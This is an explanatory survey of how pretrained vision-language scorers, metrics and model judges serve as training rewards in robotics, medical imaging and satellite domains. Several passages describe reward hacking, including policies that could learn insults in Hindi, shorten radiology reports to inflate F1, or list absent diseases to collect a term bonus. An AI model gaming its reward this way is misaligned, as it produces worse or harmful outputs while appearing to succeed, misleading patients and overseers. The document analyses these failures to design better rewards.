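In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) had more success by comparing the goal with other possible goals. They put the similarities through a softmax and gave a reward of 1 if the goal's probability exceeded a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image of a phone's screen has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "calculator", 0.25 with "clock" and 0.24 with "email". With a softmax temperature of 0.01, the probability of "calculator" is 0.94, which passes a threshold of 0.9. Adding the same amount to all three cosines doesn't change the probabilities, so shared effects cancel out, much as they do with the baseline description.

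Agents trained on a CLIP reward learned to find objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone, and their true success rate rose with the reward. The wording of the text prompt made a large difference. "Screenshot of [the app] on Android" worked better than "Open [the app]", probably because web captions describe pictures and rarely give instructions.

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scored whole videos with a model trained on instructional videos of people, with no robots in them. At the end of each attempt, the reward was the similarity between the video of the attempt and a description such as "robot closing green drawer". The robot learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. Crude graphics and unfamiliar subjects do not always make a scorer useless, so it is worth measuring how well the scorer works in the new domain.

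Later work casts more doubt on using such scores alone. *MARVL* (2026) found that rewards from vision-language models fluctuated along a correct solution instead of tracking the robot's progress. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes rewards from foundation models as tending to be very noisy and often poorly aligned with the intended goal. In *Reward-Zero*'s test, a CLIP-based score with a baseline description recognised forward progress only 72% of the time, but adding it to a hand-written reward sped up learning on robot tasks. A scorer that is too noisy to replace a real measure of success can therefore still be useful alongside one.

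### How well CLIP handles specialist images

CLIP performs poorly on medical images. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (2025) tested whether models score an image higher when it shows a given medical concept. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. CLIP averaged 54.1% over five datasets and scored 45.3% on one of them. SigLIP averaged 57.4%, and PMC-CLIP, a medical model, 58.9%.

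Specialist training does not guarantee a good scorer. In *MedicalNarratives* (2025), the widely used BiomedCLIP classified 27.8% of images correctly on average across several medical fields, and the paper's own GenMedCLIP reached 32.6%. *MedP-CLIP* (2026) averaged 54.4% on four other datasets, 1.7 points more than the next best model. At least two of those four datasets have only two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time on them. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of imaging, so a team that works on ultrasound needs a result for ultrasound. *Unifying Biomedical Vision-Language Expertise* (2025), which covers 38 datasets and nine kinds of medical imaging, found that the performance of BiomedCLIP and a similar model varied considerably from one kind to another.

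Newer models have reduced the problem in some fields. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google's MedSigLIP distinguishes 79 skin conditions from text descriptions alone better than a classifier trained on labelled images with Google's earlier dermatology model. Labels still help in grading eye damage from diabetes, where a simple classifier trained on MedSigLIP's vectors beat text descriptions by 9.8%.

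CLIP is also known to be weak on satellite images. On EuroSAT, its accuracy was 37.1 percentage points below that of a simple classifier trained on labelled data. Zavras and colleagues note that this was the largest such gap of any dataset in CLIP's original evaluation. The gap is consistent with one later rerun, in which adapting a classifier with a CLIP reward lowered its accuracy on EuroSAT.

The wording of the text prompt can also cause poor results. *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors* (Kahana, Cohen and Hoshen, 2022) used CLIP to estimate people's ages from photographs. Its average error was 8.0 years with the prompt "a person of age [number]" and 14.4 years with "a photo from my [number] birthday". It is therefore worth trying several phrasings before rejecting a scorer.

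### Negation, counting, word order and long text

CLIP often ignores the word "no", as in "a plain blue shirt with no logos" (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026, *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*). Captions usually mention what is in a picture, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of CLIP-style training captions contain a negation. Ignoring negation is a serious problem when the policy writes medical reports, because "fracture" and "no fracture" are opposite findings but may get almost the same score.

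*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) uses separate benchmarks for two kinds of error. In the first, a caption denies something that the image shows, and the model has to prefer the true caption. In the second, a caption correctly says that something is absent, and the model has to prefer the image without it. The first benchmark is more relevant to rewarding a captioner, which requires ranking texts for one image, and the second to rewarding an image generator, which requires ranking images for one text. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) likewise combines an image search with multiple-choice questions, whose answers differ only in what they affirm or deny.

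Sammani and colleagues argue that search results do not reliably measure whether a model understands negation. They instead use a multimodal language model as the judge, because such models are typically very good at answering simple yes-or-no questions about an image. A scorer built on one of these models may therefore work better than CLIP when negation matters.

Counting is harder to assess. OpenAI's model card lists it as a weakness, along with telling apart closely related classes, but gives no figures. Li and colleagues recently provided indirect evidence by having scorers choose one of 12 images from a current generator for each of 160 difficult prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. A random choice satisfied the prompt 76.5% of the time, and a perfect choice would have done so 95.6% of the time. CLIP did 3.0 points better than random, about a sixth of the possible gain.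 A scorer built on the newer Qwen3-VL and trained on the generator's own successes and failures did 5.4 points better than random, so the weakness is smaller than it was but still far from solved.

The best evidence that CLIP judges word order poorly is the garbled output of captioners trained with CLIPScore as the reward. A well-known fix is to train CLIP with shuffled captions as examples of text that doesn't match the image.

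A pretrained scorer can also be unsuited to a domain because the texts are too long. CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, including start and end markers, which is roughly 55 English words. Software usually cuts off the rest, so two reports that differ only in their hundredth word get the same score, and a policy could write anything after the limit without affecting its reward. Perspective had a similar, undocumented limit of 501 characters. Scorers built on recent vision-language models accept much longer text.

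### Why accuracy is not enough

A scorer with low benchmark accuracy can still be useful if it ranks outputs for the same input well, because subtracting a per-prompt baseline leaves only the differences between their scores. If CLIP gives three reports on one X-ray cosine similarities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23, the low values do no harm as long as the best report scores highest. Classification accuracy measures how often the scorer picks the right class from a fixed list, which may be harder or easier than ranking what the policy writes.

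The score must also mean the same thing for all the outputs that training compares. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With 1 minus the score as the reward, a bilingual model would receive 0.90 for the Hindi insult and 0.03 for the English one, so training could teach it to insult people in Hindi.

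Good benchmark accuracy can also be misleading. Even the smallest of Li and colleagues' caption-trained scorers slightly beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, but when it chose among the generator's images, its choices were 6.5 points worse than random.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) help explain why an accurate scorer can still train a policy slowly in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Accuracy measures only how often a scorer ranks two outputs correctly. Learning speed also depends on how far apart the scores are for outputs the policy is likely to produce. They measure this spread with the variance of the reward, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs for the same prompt. If nearly all likely outputs get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero. They prove a lower bound on training time that scales as the variance to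 the power −1/3, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

To test this, they tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward models whose scores were on the same scale. They used a separate, stronger reward model in place of human judgement.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
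| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved more slowly with the perfect ranking than with less accurate reward models. Among the trained models, the one in the third row would score highest on an ordinary benchmark. But Razin and colleagues found that models like it, with good accuracy on other answers but poor accuracy on the policy's own, trained the policy badly and tended to cause reward hacking.

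High reward variance is not enough if the scorer is inaccurate. One public reward model separated the answers most clearly for every policy tested, but its inaccuracy meant that training raised the reward without a matching improvement in quality. The best reward model also differed between policies. GRPO partly compensates for small reward differences by dividing them by their standard deviation, but this enlarges the scorer's errors just as much.

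### A check to run before training

A useful check therefore measures both ranking and spread on the policy's own outputs:

1. Choose about 300 inputs from the new domain and sample two outputs for each from the starting policy. Ask someone who knows the domain to mark the better one, and ask a second person to judge some of the same pairs.
2. Score every output and calculate how often the scorer prefers the one that the person preferred, counting a tie as half.
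3. For some of the inputs, sample eight outputs and calculate the standard deviation of their scores. Compare it with how much a score changes when someone rewords an output without changing its meaning.
4. Train the policy briefly, sample new pairs and repeat the measurements.

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to describe chest X-rays and is considering CLIPScore and a medical scorer. Its tests include some easy pairs of descriptions, in which one description belongs to a different patient.

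| Measurement | CLIPScore | Medical scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on easy pairs | 80% | 84% |
| Correct on pairs from the starting policy | 54% | 69% |
| Correct on pairs from the partly trained policy | 43% | 66% |
| Standard deviation across eight descriptions | 0.016 | 0.045 |
| Standard deviation across rewordings | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The two scorers look almost equally good on the easy pairs. On pairs from the starting policy, CLIPScore is right 162 times out of 300, or 54%. The 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 5.6 points, which includes 50%, so this result is compatible with guessing. This may be because rewording alone could explain 88% of the variance in CLIPScore (0.015²/0.016², the ratio of the squared standard deviations), compared with 5% for the medical scorer.

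After brief training on CLIPScore, the scorer's accuracy falls to 43%, and the interval now lies entirely below 50%. CLIPScore ranks the worse description higher more often than not, so further training would probably do harm. The medical scorer's drop from 69% to 66% is within the margin of error. If two radiologists agree on 75% of the pairs, 69% is a good result, and the hospital could reasonably start training with frequent checks on held-out data.

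No single level of agreement with labels shows that a scorer is good enough for every task. In a similar check, Rocamonde and colleagues labelled pictures of the humanoid as kneeling or not kneeling and measured how strongly CLIP's reward correlated with the labels. The correlation improved smoothly with the size of CLIP, but the trained humanoid's success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest versions. Labels can show which of two scorers is better, but a short training run is still needed to find out whether the better one is good enough.

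Other researchers have used variations of this check. Sontakke and colleagues compared videos of each robot task with the descriptions of all the tasks and confirmed that the correct description usually matched best. Baumli and colleagues first tested their scorers on recorded attempts. The larger scorers did better on this test, and agents trained with them also performed better.

Labelling 300 pairs twice takes about 20 hours at two minutes per pair, though medical pairs would take longer. This costs little compared with a failed training run, but such a small sample can easily omit the rare outputs that the scorer overrates and a policy learns to exploit.

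## What can be done when no suitable scorer exists?

The best remedy depends on how much data the project has from the new domain. If every training input has a reference output, such as a radiologist's report for each X-ray, the best-supported approach is supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning on a metric that combines several kinds of agreement with the reference. If the project has about a thousand matched image-text pairs, it can adapt CLIP. If it has only unlabelled inputs, it can reward the policy's most common answers, but this helps only if those answers are usually right.

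| Remedy | Data needed from the new domain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the policy's most common answers | Unlabelled inputs, as few as 20 | Training reinforces errors that the policy makes consistently |
| Prefer outputs that resemble real ones | Real outputs, without their inputs | The score ignores the input, so a typical output beats a correct one |
| Train a scorer on deliberately corrupted texts | Matching inputs and texts, no human judgements | The scorer detects the corruptions but not the policy's own errors |
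| Fine-tune CLIP | About 1,000 matching pairs | The scorer works only for situations that the pairs cover |
| Score against references with a domain metric | A reference output for each training input | The policy exploits whatever the metric leaves out |
| Ask a general model to judge | None, though references help | The judge misses the same faults as the policy |
| Supervised tuning without a reward | Reference outputs | The model copies the wording of its examples more than their substance |

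### Rewarding the policy's most common answer

If a model gives the same answer in most of its attempts at a question, that answer is more likely to be right than one it gives only once. *TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) uses this agreement as a reward for vision-language models. The model samples 32 answers to a question about an image, and the reward for each answer is the share of the 32 that match it. GRPO then updates the model. TTRL, an earlier method for language models, uses a simpler rule and rewards only the most common answer.

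Suppose 20 of the 32 answers for a satellite photograph are "golf course", 8 are "farmland" and 4 are "sea ice". The rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, which gives advantages of 0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. The update makes "golf course" more likely and the other two less likely, whatever the photograph shows.

The full reward also subtracts 0.75 times the entropy of the 32 answers, to encourage the model to settle on one. But the entropy is a single number for the whole group, so it lowers every reward equally and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The term therefore has no effect on the updates in Singh and colleagues' published pseudocode.

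Training on 20 unlabelled images per dataset produced average gains of 24.6 percentage points on eight image-recognition datasets and 10.0 points on eight question-answering datasets. The accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3 rose from 56.0% to 98.3% on ImageNet, from 37.2% to 89.7% on textures and from 72.3% to 90.1% on satellite photographs.

These numbers come from four-option multiple-choice questions, and the wrong options are often easy to rule out. One ImageNet question offers a neck brace, a shopping cart, a guillotine and a garbage truck. A model can hardly learn to recognise dozens of textures from 20 unlabelled pictures, so it probably recognised most of them already and learned to pick the right letter more reliably. Singh and colleagues also think that the training activates existing abilities. Transfer between datasets supports this. Training a related model on one ImageNet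 variant raised its accuracy on another, a set of artistic renditions, from 79.5% to 95.4%.

Some other models gain much less. Three 7-billion-parameter models improved by 0.1 to 2.0 points on question-answering datasets. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 became slightly worse at recognising sketches after training on 20 images, falling from 54.5% to 53.8%, but reached 95.0% with 500 images. Training took about four minutes on 20 images and more than an hour and a half on 500.

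### When the most common answer is wrong

A self-agreement reward isn't checked against any outside source of truth, so a consistent mistake earns a high reward. Singh and colleagues therefore prefer their graded reward to a majority vote, which gives a strong and misleading signal when the most common answer is wrong. The graded reward weakens that signal, but the most common answer still earns the most.

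Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *TTRSD* that both versions can do harm. They adapted the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 20 unlabelled examples and tested it on seven benchmarks, three of which appear in the table.

| Reward | WeMath | MathVerse | MMMU | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 71.3% | 60.7% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 58.3% | 66.5% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
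| Answer frequency (TTRV) | 60.1% | 63.3% | 59.3% | 56.8% |
| Agreement across views (TTRSD) | 73.6% | 67.2% | 60.5% | 61.6% |

The two simpler rewards improved the model on some benchmarks and hurt it on others, and on average they made it slightly worse. A developer without labels could not have known which benchmarks would improve.

The last method, TTRSD, collects the model's answers for the original image, a central crop that keeps 85% of each side, and a copy shrunk to 70% of its size. It rewards each answer for the original image by the share of all the collected answers that match it. It also applies the update only to the 20% of tokens whose probabilities change most when the image is blanked out, so that a noisy reward does less damage to the model's general reasoning. This raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks.

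Cropping and shrinking an image can expose mistakes that depend on framing or fine detail. They are unlikely to help with a disease the model has never learned to recognise, because the model will probably misread every version of the image in the same way.

A small labelled sample can show whether agreement among a model's answers is a safe reward. About 100 labelled questions are enough to estimate how often the majority answer is right, to within 9 or 10 points. Li and colleagues chose among 16 answers per question and found that majority vote was 1.4 to 3.8 points more accurate than their trained scorer on two standard benchmarks. On a harder set, where the most common answer was wrong for 32% of the questions, three separate scorers beat majority vote by 7.2 to 10.8 points.

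### Comparing long outputs with real ones

Self-agreement also requires answers that match exactly, which rarely happens with long texts. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, used a softer comparison for chest X-ray reports. They split each report into sentences and turned each sentence into a vector with a frozen, general-purpose text encoder. The distance between two sentences is

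d(a, b) = ½ (1 − cos(a, b))

For report A with n sentences and report B with m sentences, the *Chamfer distance* averages how far each sentence is from its closest match in the other report:

D(A, B) = ½ [ (1/n) Σ_a min_b d(a, b) + (1/m) Σ_b min_a d(a, b) ]

Sentence order makes no difference, which suits reports that list separate findings. The *Hausdorff distance* takes the largest of these closest-match distances instead of averaging them.

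Suppose a generated report correctly mentions a normal heart and the absence of a collapsed lung, but the reference also mentions fluid around the left lung. The two shared findings each have a closest-match distance of 0.05, and the missing one has 0.35. These distances average 0.05 from the generated report to the reference and 0.15 in the other direction, so the Chamfer distance, the mean of the two averages, is 0.10. The Hausdorff distance is 0.35 because it is the largest closest-match distance, which here is that of the missing finding.

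These distances can be used to choose between drafts even when the new X-ray has no reference report. Gulluk and colleagues sampled several reports from a model and kept the one closest to real reports in the training set. With GPT-5 mini, this raised BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, from 0.226 to 0.277. The score from CheXbert, a program that detects 14 conditions in a report, rose less, from 0.697 to 0.727. These are the best results from many variants of the method, so they are somewhat optimistic.

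The distance to old reports does not depend on the X-ray. A report of a healthy chest resembles thousands of others, so it may score well even if the patient has a tumour. This makes the method a reasonable way to remove oddly written drafts but a dangerous training reward, because the policy could learn to write the same typical report for every patient.

### Training a scorer without human judgements

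Training a scorer that takes the image as input requires examples of good and bad descriptions, and a program can produce the bad ones. Li and colleagues trained a linear scorer on top of Qwen3-VL this way. Producing 22,000 pairs of real and corrupted captions took ten seconds on one processor core. The scorer beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench and roughly matched it on two other benchmarks.

A linear scorer trained on 15,000 corrupted-caption pairs also outperformed one trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset. It scored 3 to 4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench and 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench.

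The method did use some human labels, because Li and colleagues chose which layer of Qwen3-VL to read by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer. They did not use VL-RewardBench to make any of their choices, so the result there is better evidence.

The bad examples must differ from the good ones only in the facts. When Li and colleagues used captions written by a model as the bad examples and human captions as the good ones, accuracy fell to 36%, below chance. The scorer had learned differences in author, length and style. When the bad examples were captions from other images, the scorer reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. A hospital using this method should edit real reports, for example by changing "left" to "right", instead of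 pairing an X-ray with another patient's report.

There is little evidence so far that such a scorer can train a policy. In the one experiment of this kind, Li and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of the policy's own captions and measured the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture.

| How the preferred caption was chosen | Captions with a missing object |
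|---|---|
| No training | 44.6% |
| At random | 41.2% |
| By checking the objects mentioned | 41.4% |
| By the scorer trained on corrupted captions | 39.0% |

Random choices produced more than half of the improvement, so the scorer itself may have contributed only a little.

Retraining the scorer on the policy's own mistakes made it better at selecting captions, but required a checker to find those mistakes. The checker used existing lists of the objects in each photograph. In a new domain without such lists, people would have to mark the mistakes.

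### Adapting CLIP with about a thousand pairs

If a few people or a program can write correct descriptions of in-domain images, fine-tuning CLIP is a direct way to improve its scores. In *Towards a Unified Agent with Foundation Models* (2023), Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues needed CLIP to recognise when a simulated robot arm had completed a step such as placing a red object on a blue one, but the original CLIP gave correct and incorrect descriptions nearly the same scores.

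Researchers fine-tuned CLIP on images of objects in various positions, paired with matching descriptions. Precision (the share of accepted descriptions that were correct) and recall (the share of correct descriptions that were accepted) both rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. About 1,000 pairs were enough for their tasks.

The tuned scorer then supplied rewards for intermediate steps:

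1. A language model splits the task into steps, such as grasping the red object and placing it on the blue one.
2. The robot attempts the task, and CLIP compares the camera images with the description of each step.
3. If a similarity exceeds 0.8, the system stores the attempt up to that moment as a success.
4. The policy learns to imitate the stored attempts.

This is closer to best-of-n filtering than to REINFORCE, because the policy copies successes and never learns directly from failures. Di Palo and colleagues therefore preferred high precision to high recall, since the policy would copy a false success, while missing a real one only means making some extra attempts.

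The extra rewards helped most with stacking all three objects, which random movements achieve less than once in a million steps. The agent with CLIP's rewards learned quickly, while an agent that relied only on the final reward had not yet received any reward.

The descriptions for fine-tuning came from a program that read the objects' positions from the simulator. That program could have rewarded the robot directly, so the experiment shows that the adaptation works but not that it saves labour. The adaptation would be useful in practice with real cameras, where the positions are unknown. Di Palo and colleagues report that the tuned CLIP also matched descriptions to real images of a robot arm and a human hand, but they did not test it on objects missing from the fine-tuning data.

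Sometimes another group has already adapted a model to the domain. RemoteCLIP covers aerial and satellite photographs, and BiomedCLIP covers medical images. For the game Minecraft, the MineDojo project fine-tuned its models on a large collection of videos, posts and tutorials from the internet, and used them to help agents learn tasks with rare rewards. Such models still need testing on the policy's own outputs, because accuracy can vary widely within a domain, as BiomedCLIP's does between kinds of medical images. Specialist training also does not remove the weaknesses of the contrastive loss, so a medical CLIP may still score ungrammatical reports highly.

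### Choosing a metric for chest X-ray reports

When every training image has a reference report, the scorer can compare the generated report with the reference instead of interpreting the image. Radiology has several metrics for this. RadGraph F1 extracts clinical terms and the relations between them from both reports and measures the overlap. RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1, BERTScore and other measures, weighted to agree better with radiologists' assessments. GREEN uses a language model to count matched findings and clinically significant errors.

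In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) tuned the same model, RadVLM, on four different metrics. RadVLM is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that had already been trained on more than a million chest X-ray examples. GLEU is a general measure of overlap between word sequences. Lower RadCliQ scores are better.

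| Training reward | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 19.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

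Training on RadGraph F1 alone improved that metric slightly, made every other metric worse and more than halved the length of the reports. The other three rewards improved all the metrics and raised RadGraph F1 more than training on it did, although this comparison is inexact because the reward and the evaluation used different variants of the metric.

The reports are probably short because an F1 score can rise when the model omits uncertain findings. Suppose the reference contains ten findings. A report with eight findings, four of them correct, has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.44. If the model includes only the three findings it is most confident in and all are correct, precision is 1.00, recall is 0.30 and F1 rises to 0.46. The shorter report scores higher even though it omits one more true finding.

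GLEU's results are encouraging for fields that have no specialist metrics. GLEU contains no medical knowledge, but training on it improved every clinical measure almost as much as training on RadCliQ did. The GLEU model beats the RadCliQ model on GREEN, which may be because GREEN tends to favour longer reports. Length cannot explain the GLEU model's improvement over the original model, whose reports were nearly as long.

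### Combining rewards in UniRG

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, built a system called UniRG that uses a combined reward in two stages. It also starts from Qwen3-VL and supervised tuning, with data from more than 560,000 X-ray studies. The first stage of reinforcement learning uses

R₁ = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph F1

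where SembScore compares the conditions that CheXbert finds in the two reports. The second stage adds a language model that counts clinical errors:

R₂ = R₁ + 0.5 × 1/(errors + 1)

Reducing the errors from one to none raises this reward by 0.25, while reducing them from five to four raises it by only 0.017. The error term therefore rewards perfecting a good report much more than improving a bad one. The second stage also has a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the model from the first stage.

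The full recipe scored best on the reciprocal of RadCliQ, where higher is better. Removing the KL penalty lowered the score by 2.4%. Using the combined reward in a single stage without the penalty lowered it by 4.9%, and using only one metric as the reward lowered it by 11.4%.

Four radiologists from three countries also rated reports by UniRG and three other models on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows their ratings next to RadCliQ scores from a private dataset that UniRG had not trained on. The ratings and the error counts come from a different dataset, CheXpert Plus.

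| Model | 1/RadCliQ | Radiologists' overall rating | Serious false findings per report | Serious omissions per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG | 1.11 | 3.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 0.89 | 3.56 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 0.92 | 3.41 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The radiologists preferred UniRG, which is stronger evidence than any automatic metric that the combined reward improved the reports. But its lead over GPT-5 is much smaller in their ratings than in RadCliQ, where GPT-5 ranks last. The different datasets may explain part of this, but a more likely cause is that RadCliQ also rewards wording that resembles the reference, and GPT-5 had no special training in how these hospitals write. A policy trained on RadCliQ is therefore rewarded both for finding disease and for copying the local style, in a score that doesn't separate the two.

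### Set distances as a reward

Gulluk and colleagues also used their set distances for training. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the generated report and the reference. They tuned three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets. The table gives the average results on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays.

| Training | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
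| Supervised only | 0.316 | 0.202 | 0.495 |
| Exact match with the reference | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.473 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

An exact-match reward suits mathematics answers but not free text, because two correct reports almost never have the same wording. The set distances give partial credit and improved all three averages. On the other dataset, ReXGradient, the Chamfer distance worked better than the Hausdorff distance, so it isn't clear in advance which to choose. The gains were also inconsistent. On ReXGradient, the Chamfer reward lowered the smallest model's RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224.

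This method replaces a medical scorer with a general text encoder, which makes it easy to apply in other fields. But the encoder is also a frozen scorer. If it gives "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" similar vectors, a correct finding and its opposite will earn nearly the same reward. A team can check for this beforehand by scoring real reports against copies with a single negation added or removed.

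### Asking a general model to judge

A general language or vision-language model can judge outputs in fields where no metric exists. In medical reporting, it often compares a generated report with a reference. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-30B this way in *Beyond N-grams* to grade accuracy, relevance and completeness. They combined its grades with two simpler rewards, one for matching word sequences and one for medical content. They gave the simpler rewards most of the weight at first, then gradually shifted it to the judge.

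On MIMIC-CXR, the model scored 0.101 on ROUGE-L with the judge as its only reward, compared with 0.192 with word sequences alone and 0.271 with all three rewards. ROUGE-L measures word overlap and is part of the medical-content reward, so this comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage and does not establish that the reports were clinically worse. On the IU-Xray dataset, training with the judge alone gave a score of 0.288, almost the same as with the medical-content reward.

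The medical-content reward also has a loophole, because it gives a bonus for each term from a list of important medical words, whether or not the term appears in the reference. A policy could earn the bonus by mentioning diseases that the patient doesn't have, and only a cap on the total limits this.

Liu and colleagues also tried a language-model judge as the main reward and reached 0.77 on the reciprocal of RadCliQ, compared with 1.23 for UniRG. This comparison again favours UniRG, which trained on RadCliQ's components. UniRG also uses a judge in its second stage. The number of errors fell steadily only when the judge was part of the reward, but the same judge counted those errors. The evidence better supports adding a judge to other measures than relying on a judge alone.

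Without a reference, the judge has to interpret the image itself. The radiologists found that GPT-5 left out about one serious finding per report, and a judge that misses a finding cannot penalise a policy for omitting it. Newer models may do better, but a team should measure this on in-domain examples. Labels can also help improve the judge's instructions. ArtifactReward used about 200 labelled images to find a better question.

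### Labels for a reward or for supervised tuning

Reference outputs can be used to compute a reward or to train the model directly, without a scorer. Two of the chest X-ray projects compared these uses. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on MIMIC-CXR using supervised tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, and the two in sequence.

| Training | BERTScore | SembScore | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
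|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.449 | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Used alone, the two methods had almost the same overall score, even though reinforcement learning trained directly on metrics like these. Using both was clearly better, but the combined run also trained for two more passes through the data.

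Gundersen and colleagues found a similar result. Reinforcement learning alone gave a better RadCliQ score than supervised tuning alone (1.05 compared with 1.14), but RadCliQ was its reward. On GREEN, which neither method trained on, supervised tuning scored 29.1, reinforcement learning scored 25.8, and combining the two scored 32.7. Supervised tuning was also better than reinforcement learning at drawing boxes around body parts and abnormalities on all four test sets, and the combination was again the best.

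Supervised tuning is the better first use of a small set of references. It needs no scorer, and it teaches the model outputs that it would rarely sample on its own. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model already samples, and it has to generate many of them. Gundersen and colleagues sampled 8 reports per image and Liu and colleagues sampled 16, whereas supervised tuning trains on each reference directly.

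The same references can then supply the reward for a second stage. The team should keep some of them out of both stages for evaluation. Supervised tuning alone may be enough if there are few references or if no available metric matches experts' judgments of the policy's outputs.

Paying people to compare outputs makes more sense later in training, once the outputs are good enough for the differences between them to matter. Early on, when two reports both miss the same disease, a reference report can teach the model to find it, but a comparison cannot. Choosing the better of two reports usually takes less time than writing a new one, and the comparisons can train a reward model or tune the policy through direct preference optimisation.
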